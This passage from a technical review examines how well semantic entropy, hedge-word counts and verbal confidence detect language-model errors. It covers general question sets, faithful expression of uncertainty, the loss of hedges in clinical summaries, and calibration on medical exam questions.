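Five question sets tested for ordinary errors: TriviaQA, CoQA, SciQA (questions about scholarly research), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A reply counted as right if it contained the reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently could be marked wrong. In a check of 200 SciQA replies, human judges accepted 77%, but only 65% met the rule. The figures for TriviaQA were 87.5% and 85%, so the SciQA scores are less reliable.

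A sixth set, SelfAware, contains unanswerable questions and answerable ones that resemble them. Tomani and colleagues give "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" as an example of an unanswerable question. On this set, the AUROC measures how well a score separates the two kinds.

The table gives the AUROCs for the RLHF models:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | Hedge count |
|---|---|---|---|
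| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Wrong answers, SciQA | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers, CoQA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Wrong answers, StrategyQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers, GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Mean for wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable questions, SelfAware | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For wrong answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.69, while hedge counts averaged 0.53, barely better than chance. For unanswerable questions, hedge counts did better, at 0.75 compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy.

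The results behind these averages varied widely by dataset. Semantic entropy did far better than hedge counts on trivia, matched them on StrategyQA and was useless on mathematics. On CoQA, right answers tended to contain more hedge words than wrong ones. Grouping answers by meaning added little on average, since predictive entropy had the same mean without it.

Where semantic entropy works well, rejecting the answers with the highest entropy can raise accuracy noticeably. On TriviaQA, rejecting the top 5% raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and rejecting the top 25% raised it to 92.6%. A score with an AUROC near the average of 0.69 is much less useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% means withholding 52% of its right answers.

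Filtering by hedge count caught about half of the unanswerable questions but wrongly rejected 10% of the answerable ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 10 in every 100 questions are unanswerable, the filter catches about 5 of them and also rejects 9 of the 90 answerable questions, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the negative log-likelihood of the RLHF model's replies predicted which replies were unsafe better than hedge counts did.

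### Why the two signals catch different failures

A model that lacks a fact may give a different name or date in each sampled answer, but state each one flatly, because that is how people usually write about names and dates. Semantic entropy is high and the hedge count is zero. When a question has no answer, the model may reply every time that nobody can know, so the replies contain hedges but have low entropy because they all mean the same thing. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes this pattern in Llama 3.1, whose consistent refusals to answer had low semantic entropy. It also finds that combining the two signals helps detect errors.

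Tomani and colleagues found that RLHF models hedged much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable questions they got wrong. The models used an average of 4.79 hedge words in replies to unanswerable questions, compared with 1.92 in wrong answers to answerable questions and 1.67 in all replies to answerable questions. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that hedge words mark anything the model does not know, with unanswerable questions as the extreme case, because the models would then also hedge heavily in their wrong answers. Hedge counts separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while semantic entropy scored 0.47.

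Hedging therefore depended much more on the kind of question than on whether the model knew the answer. This does not prove that the model had detected that a question was unanswerable. Tomani and colleagues counted hedge words per reply, not per sentence, so longer replies could have higher counts without expressing more doubt. The subject may also matter, since any text about the future or matters of opinion is likely to contain "may" and "might", whoever writes it.

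RLHF made the sampled answers more alike, and the mean predictive entropy of wrong answers on SelfAware fell from 10.34 to 4.63. Entropy still distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before. For unanswerable questions, the AUROC of hedge counts rose from 0.69 to 0.75, while the AUROC of predictive entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested the division of labour on newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They put each factual question to a model in up to 30 wordings and under several instructions, and then sorted the questions that it had originally got wrong into three types:

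- errors that at least one rewording or other change corrected
- errors that nothing corrected, but where the model expressed doubt at least once
- errors that nothing corrected, and where the model never expressed doubt

Kim and colleagues call the last type "confabulations", which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on the original questions. Methods based on doubt in the model's wording were best at detecting errors with expressed doubt and worst at detecting those without it. This is nearly true by definition, and only two of the methods used wording. The more useful result is that methods based on the model's internal activations did better on the persistent, confident errors. Tan and colleagues found the same for errors that repeat.

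When no instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", 36% of its errors were persistent and confident. When one did, the share fell to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions. The seven detectors that use uncertainty missed half of the persistent, confident errors that remained.

### Limits of the hedge count

Counting hedge words is a crude way to measure uncertainty. The best reply to the iPhone question might be "Einstein died in 1955, half a century before the first iPhone", which scores zero because it contains no hedge. A rambling reply that uses "perhaps" three times scores three, even if every use concerns a side issue.

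Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and later models may hedge more or less, depending on how their developers trained them. Tomani and colleagues tested only one model family, so even in 2024 readers could not tell from the results how widely the pattern held.

The biggest obstacle to using the result in medicine is the kind of question tested. The iPhone question rests on a false assumption, and the right response is to point that out. "Will this patient's cancer come back?" has no certain answer either, but a doctor can give the odds and explain what would change them. A filter that rejects hedged replies would block that answer.

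A medical question may also be unanswerable because the person asking left out a detail, and hedging seems to be a poor guide to when this has happened. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on factual questions with the key detail removed. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

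The wording of the answers gave little sign of the extra risk. Raters found hedges in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The researchers had told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Even so, the result suggests that the high hedge counts on SelfAware do not extend to questions that are merely vague.

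### Whether hedges match internal uncertainty

A hedge could still be useful if it reflected how much the model's own answers vary. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this in 16 models on ten question sets. They split each reply into assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$ and had another language model rate how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. They then drew 20 more replies and took the share that agreed with the assertion as the model's confidence in it. The score of a reply is

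$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes without hedging that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, so its decisiveness is 1, but only 12 of 20 further replies agree. Its confidence is then 0.6, and the score is also 0.6. If the model adds "probably" and its decisiveness drops to 0.7, the score rises to 0.9.

The score for a whole question set weights every level of confidence equally, so a model cannot do well just by being sure of most answers. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its score on each reply equals its confidence in that reply, and an even spread of confidence from 0 to 1 averages 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that random hedging also scores about 0.5.

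Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many replies contained no hedges and sounded decisive even when the further replies disagreed. On SelfAware, one of the ten question sets, scores were between 0.40 and 0.61. Even with the best instruction for each question set, the models' averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu, Yona and colleagues got larger gains, of up to 61%, from prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence.

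These scores depend on how decisive a phrase sounds to people. A model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, which a reader or program could learn to translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 question sets. They told each model to use a hedge when unsure, again estimated its confidence by repeated sampling, and averaged that confidence over the sentences containing each phrase.

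Within one question set, a phrase's average confidence predicted the confidence in new sentences with a mean error of 0.08–0.16. Across different sets, the error rose to 0.12–0.29, so a phrase that signals 70% confidence on one topic may signal 50% on another.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across question sets, but largely because sentences without any hedge ranked at the top. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation between question sets was 0.86. It fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The ranking mainly preserves the distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences across topics. This partly supports simply counting hedge words, but it also means that the difference between "possibly" and "probably" in a model's reply deserves little trust.

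Hedges are more informative in the reasoning that some models write before they answer than in the final answer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares the number of hedges in this reasoning with the number of phrases that signal checking. The resulting score had a mean AUROC of 0.79 over seven models and three sets of difficult questions. When the reasoning contained no hedges, which was the case for only a quarter of the questions, the answer was right 96.1% of the time. Hedges may be more informative there partly because the reasoning includes the alternatives the model considered, while the final answer, which is all that many users see, leaves them out.

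Training can also bring hedges closer to the model's internal uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give each sentence a confidence score, rewarding scores that matched the agreement between sampled answers. A second model then rewrote the sentences with hedges that fit the scores. The match between hedges and internal uncertainty improved on a wide range of tasks without a loss of accuracy.

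But a hedge that perfectly matches the spread of sampled answers contains no more information than the spread. When the model repeats the same error in every sample, entropy is low and the hedge would be missing too. Matching could also remove what made hedge counts useful on SelfAware, where they captured something that entropy did not. If all ten samples say that nobody can know the answer, the model would have to say so with complete confidence to match them perfectly.

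### Hedges in clinical notes

In the studies so far, a hedge was at least meant to express doubt about the model's answer. Hedges in clinical notes have a different purpose. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" is reporting how strong the evidence is, and the phrase may lead to another scan instead of immediate treatment. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) is telling the next doctor that the question is still open, and may be entirely sure that this is the correct reading of the image.

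A language model that summarises the report should repeat the hedge. If ten sampled summaries all contain "possible pneumonia", the hedge count is one in each, and semantic entropy is zero because the summaries agree on the report's meaning. Now suppose the report contains an unclear abbreviation, and five summaries contain "possible pneumonia" while the other five contain "possible pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). The hedge count is still one in each, but semantic entropy rises because the summaries name two different conditions. The hedge count therefore doesn't separate doubt about the patient from doubt about the text.

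Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether language models preserve such hedges. Their benchmark has 1,200 documents, with 200 of each of six types: assessments, accounts of the hospital stay and discharge diagnoses from discharge summaries; findings and impressions from radiology reports; and full pathology reports. A program searched them for phrases that signal certainty or doubt and linked each to the condition it describes. This produced 9,184 pairs of phrase and condition at five levels:

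| Level | Meaning | Typical phrases | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient does not have the condition | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable | More likely present than absent | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | One reasonable possibility | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | The available information cannot settle it | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
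| Not asserted | Something to check or monitor | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

Three models each wrote a short summary for the next clinician and rewrote the document in plain language for the patient. Du and colleagues then looked for each condition in the output and checked whether it still had the same level of certainty. Each task had one version with basic instructions and another that told the model to use only information from the source and added, "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

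The percentages below refer to the conditions that the model kept in its output:

| Task and model | Same certainty, basic instructions | Same certainty, explicit instructions | Made definite, basic instructions | Made definite, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
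| Clinician summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Clinician summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Clinician summary, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

With basic instructions, the models preserved the level of certainty less than half the time. By far most often, they changed it by dropping the hedging phrase and stating the condition as a fact. Added hedging was rare, at about 1 to 2%. Explicit instructions helped the clinician summaries most, by 12 to 19 percentage points. The patient versions gained only 7 to 10 points, and patients are least able to check a diagnosis against the original report.

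The models also left out many conditions, which is partly what a summary is for. With basic instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 33 of every 100 conditions in its patient versions. Of those 33, about 11 had their original level of certainty and about 15 had become definite.

A filter based on hedge counts would pass these errors more easily than faithful summaries. A summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" has fewer hedge words, so it looks more certain. Entropy would also miss the error if every sampled summary dropped the same word. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, did little to reveal these errors either, with scores between 82% and 86% for every model, task and set of instructions.

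Gemini 2.5 Flash was much better at recognising levels of certainty than at preserving them. It chose the right level for 78.4% of 500 examples when given a short passage, a named condition and definitions of the five levels. It was most reliable on conditions that the text ruled out and least reliable on "possible" ones, which it had to distinguish from "probable" ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the models can identify hedges but do not prioritise keeping them when the task calls for short, fluent text.

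The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted pairs and judged 82% correct on average. "Possible" and "could be" are each listed under two levels, so the program could assign them to either. About a third of the pairs are plain negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and losing the "no" is a different error from losing a "possible". The lists also omit plain-language equivalents such as "the doctors are not sure", which may make the patient versions look worse than they are.

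## Entropy measures on medical examination questions

Multiple-choice exams make sampled answers easy to compare. Two answers agree if they choose the same option, regardless of the rest of the text, so comparing them doesn't require an entailment model. If entropy measures failed on these exams, they would be unlikely to work on free text.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on medical exam questions and found that semantic entropy worked well for eight of the models. Two years earlier, another team had found the measure little better than chance on similar questions.

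### Ten models and eleven specialties

Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 four-option questions. Of these, 870 came from S-MedQA, which combines US licensing exams with Indian entrance exams. They cover six common specialties, with 145 questions each: cardiology, gastroenterology, infectious diseases, neurology, obstetrics and gynaecology, and paediatrics. The other 940 came from MedExQA and cover biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology.

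Each model wrote a short answer that began with the letter of its chosen option. For semantic entropy, it answered ten times at a temperature of 0.6. The software shuffled the options before each answer, so a model that tends to pick "A" when guessing would choose different options across the ten answers and look uncertain.

With four options, the entropy of the ten choices cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), a follow-up on 2,364 licensing-exam questions, converts the entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by log 4 and subtracting the result from 1. Seven votes for one option and three for another give an entropy of 0.61 nats and a confidence of 0.56.

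Semantic entropy did better overall than three cheaper measures: the negative log-likelihood of one answer, its average token log-probability, and a confidence rating from the model itself. The table shows results for semantic entropy from a second run at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
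| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 58% | 0.806 | 0.048 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 78% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 77% | 0.858 | 0.036 | 0.112 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | General | 47% | 0.665 | 0.078 | 0.293 |
| Mixtral 8x7B v0.1 | General | 60% | 0.708 | 0.040 | 0.225 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 84% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
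| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Biomedical | 67% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Biomedical | 70% | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.140 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Mistral's 0.293 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. The higher temperature made little difference to most models, but it lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-70B and worsened its calibration.

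Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate model, yet at a temperature of 0.6 its entropy had the highest AUROC. One possible reason is that small models make more errors that vary from sample to sample, which entropy detects easily, as Tan and colleagues found on general questions. In the follow-up, the same model had an AUROC of 0.77 and ranked fifth of nine. It was also among the worst calibrated models in the first study.

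Biomedical training did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates. OpenBioLLM-70B did worse than Llama 3.1 70B on all four measures in the table. In the follow-up, it had the highest AUROC of the nine models, at 0.90, but the smaller biomedical model scored 0.76, below Llama 3.1 8B at 0.83. Both biomedical models build on the older Llama 3, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the medical training.

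### Differences between specialties and question types

An overall score can hide large differences between specialties. Testoni and Calixto tested GPT-4.1 separately, and it answered between 88% and 94% of questions correctly in ten of the eleven fields. The AUROC of its semantic entropy was 0.95 in clinical psychology and 0.90 in cardiology, but about 0.75 in neurology and 0.71 in laboratory science. These figures are based on few errors, roughly 15 in cardiology and six or seven in clinical psychology, so a small number of answers could change them considerably.

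Every model did poorly in the eleventh field, speech-language pathology. Accuracy was between 27% and 35% for the ten open models and 31% for GPT-4.1, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50. Such uniformly poor results could reflect faults in the questions or the answer key as well as missing knowledge.

More accurate models were not always better calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated.

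Definitions were the easiest type of question for eight of the ten models, perhaps because they resemble the glossaries and encyclopaedias in the training text. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest for seven. OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on procedures, at 72%, but its entropy on those questions was the worst calibrated and the worst at picking out errors, so choosing a model for surgical questions by accuracy alone would give the least useful warning signal.

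Testoni and Calixto also used repeated samples to produce a shortlist of options instead of a score, a method called conformal prediction. The model first answers questions with known answers 20 times each, and the software finds the share of votes that the right option reaches on 90% of these questions. For a new question, the software lists every option with at least that share. The cut-off was seven of 20 votes for Llama 3.1 70B and four for OpenBioLLM-70B.

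On the six common specialties, DeepSeek-R1-70B's shortlists contained the right option 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1%, but its shortlists averaged 1.40 options. Llama 3.1 70B reached 85.5% and missed the 90% target in every specialty, although its semantic entropy had looked good.

### A cheaper signal from reasoning traces

Sampling ten answers takes even more compute with reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace for each answer. Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of uncertainty in a single trace. They counted its tokens, its self-directed questions, and its uses of "Wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders a step.

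They then fitted a linear regression that predicts from these three counts whether the answer is right. It learned from 40% of the questions, with the correct answers supplied, and they tested it on the remaining 60%. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the prediction. The table gives the results for the common specialties:

| Measure | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
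|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Counts from the reasoning trace | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the counts closed about 70% of the gap in AUROC between the negative log-likelihood and semantic entropy. For s1.1-32B, they were no better than the negative log-likelihood. They were the best calibrated of the four measures on both models, but the comparison favours them because the regression was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of questions. In the less common specialties, the counts again worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little for s1.1-32B.

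In DeepSeek-R1-70B, more uses of "Wait" predicted a wrong answer, while in s1.1-32B they were slightly associated with a right one. A regression fitted to one model could therefore give misleading results for another. *SELFDOUBT* addresses this by building a separate list of hedging and checking words for each model from unlabelled traces.

In both models, longer traces were associated with more errors. On general questions, *U-Space* (2026) finds that right and wrong answers overlap substantially in length. Length can therefore help compare groups of answers but is a poor basis for judging a single answer.

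### Poor results with Llama 2

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (July 2024), Wu, Yu and Zhou reported far worse results for entropy. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. PubMedQA asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts that the model can read. For the entropy measures, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.5.

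Wu and colleagues suspected that medical knowledge is so thin in the training text that a model can invent an answer and repeat it with confidence, which keeps the entropy low. They therefore proposed a method, Two-phase Verification, that checks the model's explanation instead of resampling its answer:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. It writes one question to check the factual claim in each step.
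3. It answers these questions without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers them again, this time with the claim in view.
5. DeBERTa checks whether each pair of answers means the same thing, using two-way entailment.

The uncertainty score is the share of steps for which the two answers differ. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation includes the claim that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload. The check question is which condition these cells typically indicate. If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" on its own but "iron overload" after reading the claim, the step counts as inconsistent. One such step out of five gives a score of 0.2.

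The method adapts Chain-of-Verification, which has only one round of answers and asks the model whether each agrees with the explanation. Wu and colleagues added the second round because the model's judgements of "consistent" were unreliable, and because an independent answer can be correct but differ from the claim in scope. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Model and question set | Predictive entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Chain-of-Verification | Two-phase Verification |
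|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PubMedQA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 7B, MedQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 7B, MedMCQA | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 13B, PubMedQA | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 13B, MedQA | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 13B, MedMCQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Two-phase Verification had the highest average, 0.59, but that is too low to be much use as a filter. The method also depends on the model knowing enough to answer its own questions. Wu and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge from Wikipedia, but the passages they retrieved were mostly irrelevant.

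### Giving filler words less weight

In *Word-Sequence Entropy*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) blamed the weak results partly on words that carry little meaning. These words accounted for most of the measured uncertainty when Llama 2 7B Chat answered MedMCQA questions in free text. Duan and colleagues had already addressed this problem by weighting each token by its relevance. But tokenizers often split rare medical terms into several tokens, whose separate weights can be inconsistent, so Wang and colleagues gave each whole word a single weight.

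The relevance $R(w)$ of a word is 1 minus the similarity between the answer with the word and the answer without it. The uncertainty of an answer $s$ is the sum over its words $w$ and their tokens $t$, where $p(t)$ is the probability of a token given the text before it:

$$U(s) = \sum_{w \in s} R(w) \sum_{t \in w} -\log p(t)$$

Multiplying each word's negative log probability by its relevance reduces how much filler words add to the total uncertainty score. A filler word with a probability of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.05 adds 0.08 instead of 1.61, while a disease name with a probability of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9 still adds 1.08 of its original 1.20.

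The second step favours answers that resemble the others. With $K$ sampled answers and a similarity $S_{li}$ between answers $l$ and $i$, word-sequence entropy is

$$\text{WSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log\left(e^{-U(s_i)} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{l \neq i} S_{li}\,e^{-U(s_l)}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues set the constant $d$ to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other answers by a thousand, so agreement between answers can easily outweigh an answer's own probability. The score can fall below zero, but this does not affect the ranking.

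They tested seven open models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat, Mistral v0.1 and Vicuna, with five samples at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven models. SAR, the method of Duan and colleagues, weights both tokens and answers:

| Question set | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR | Word-sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
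| PubMedQA | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MedQuAD | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| MedQA | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| MedMCQA | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The weighting helped on average, but results differed more between question sets than between methods. All the measures did best on COVID-QA, where the model could read a relevant text, and every entropy measure was close to chance on MedMCQA.

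Wang and colleagues also used the word-level score to choose among the five sampled answers. On COVID-QA, picking the answer with the lowest uncertainty raised the Zephyr model's accuracy from 19% to 25%.

These results depend on similarity tools that had no specific medical training. The tools often rated an answer as almost unchanged whichever word was removed, so no keyword stood out. Wang and colleagues therefore used two tools and took the lower similarity. A similar tool also marked the answers, accepting any whose similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5, so an answer that named the wrong condition in otherwise similar words could pass.

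### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues obtained almost the same AUROCs for semantic entropy on MedQA and MedMCQA as Wu and colleagues, so the low figures from 2024 were not unique to one team. No study has changed one factor at a time, but the published results give some indication of which differences matter.

Low accuracy may be part of the explanation. Llama 2 7B got only 30% of MedQA and 34% of MedMCQA right in the test by Wu and colleagues. A model that mostly guesses gets some questions right by luck, and the spread of its answers cannot show which ones. But accuracy cannot explain everything, because Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.868 with an accuracy of 42%. The two weakest results in the Amsterdam study came from Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which, like Llama 2, date from 2023. How developers trained a model may therefore matter more than its accuracy.

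The answer format probably made a large difference too. Testoni and Calixto grouped answers by the chosen option and shuffled the options each time. Wu and colleagues grouped text by meaning, as in the original method, and mention no shuffling. If the options stay in the same order, a model with a fixed preference for one position keeps choosing the same answer and so appears confident.

The follow-up by Testoni and Calixto shows how much the options themselves can help. They rewrote exam questions without options and had GPT-5-mini group the free-text answers:

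| Model | Accuracy, options | Accuracy, free text | Confidence, options | Confidence, free text | Brier score, options | Brier score, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 37% | 60% | 71% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73% | 50% | 83% | 88% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 69% | 93% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points, but confidence fell only slightly for GPT-5.1 and rose for the other two. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the original answer key not crediting reasonable alternatives. An intensive care doctor agreed with the automatic marking on 89% of the answers checked. The figures concern calibration, so entropy might still have ranked the free-text answers well.

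The number of samples probably explains the least. Li and Du gained about 0.03 in AUROC by sampling ten answers instead of five, whereas the Amsterdam results and those of Wu and colleagues differ by about 0.3 for most models.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Wu and colleagues attributed low entropy to the model repeating a wrong answer, an explanation that also applies to much stronger models. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to provoke such errors. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar problem triggers a habitual solution that does not fit the case. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner and a brain bleed is among the options, but a bleed there is impossible because the patient has no brain.

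Five doctors averaged 66% on these questions. The four best language models tested scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. On a question about blood pressure in a patient with amputated limbs, o1 proposed a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

To measure uncertainty, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, and used the agreement between answers as the model's confidence. All four models were overconfident, especially smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. Of the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 runs and eight correctly in at most four. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues call those eight "confidently incorrect", although a question can get this label even if the wrong runs chose different options.

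The design may exaggerate the overconfidence. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so the small changes in age were the main source of variation, and a higher temperature might have produced more disagreement. They also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet these cases in practice. But the weakness persists in newer models. *MedEinst* (2026) tested GPT-5 on diagnostic traps of this kind and found that the model sometimes invented a mechanism to make contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

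Ordinary exam questions can produce the same failure in small models. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on 200 MedQA questions, each worded five ways, at a temperature of zero. The model gave the same answer to all five wordings on 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on those 127 questions was therefore 39%, about the same as its overall accuracy of 40%, so this model's consistency did not indicate whether it was right.

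In the follow-up by Testoni and Calixto, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. After they added a sentence saying that the patient identified as homosexual, it switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV, for which the case gave no evidence, and its confidence stayed high. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have missed this error.

Checking with a second model catches some repeated errors but not all. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 15 multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model got wrong. The two chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as often as chance would predict. Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of six models on clinical decisions, MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared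 only 9.3% of the clinical concepts they cited to support it.

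## Grouping clinical answers by meaning: the women's health study

When a model answers a clinical question in its own words, software has to decide which of its answers mean the same thing. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on exam questions with the answer options removed, and specialists checked a sample of the results. The software grouped the answers correctly on only 30% of the sampled questions, yet semantic entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones.

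### Ten short answers to each question

The questions came from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Part One mostly tests factual knowledge, and Part Two mostly tests clinical reasoning. The questions are in a private database, so they are unlikely to appear in any model's training text. The researchers started with 1,824 questions and dropped those that needed an image or table and those that did not suit a short answer. The paper reports that 1,644 remained, though its counts by question type add up to 1,670.

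GPT-4o answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and a language model then grouped the answers by two-way entailment. The researchers compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which reflects how improbable the exact wording of an answer is. For perplexity, they treated the answer with the lowest score as the model's reply, and for semantic entropy they used the reply from the largest group. They also used two-way entailment to judge whether the reply matched the exam's answer.

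| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, discrete version | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Part One | 58% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Part Two | 43% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
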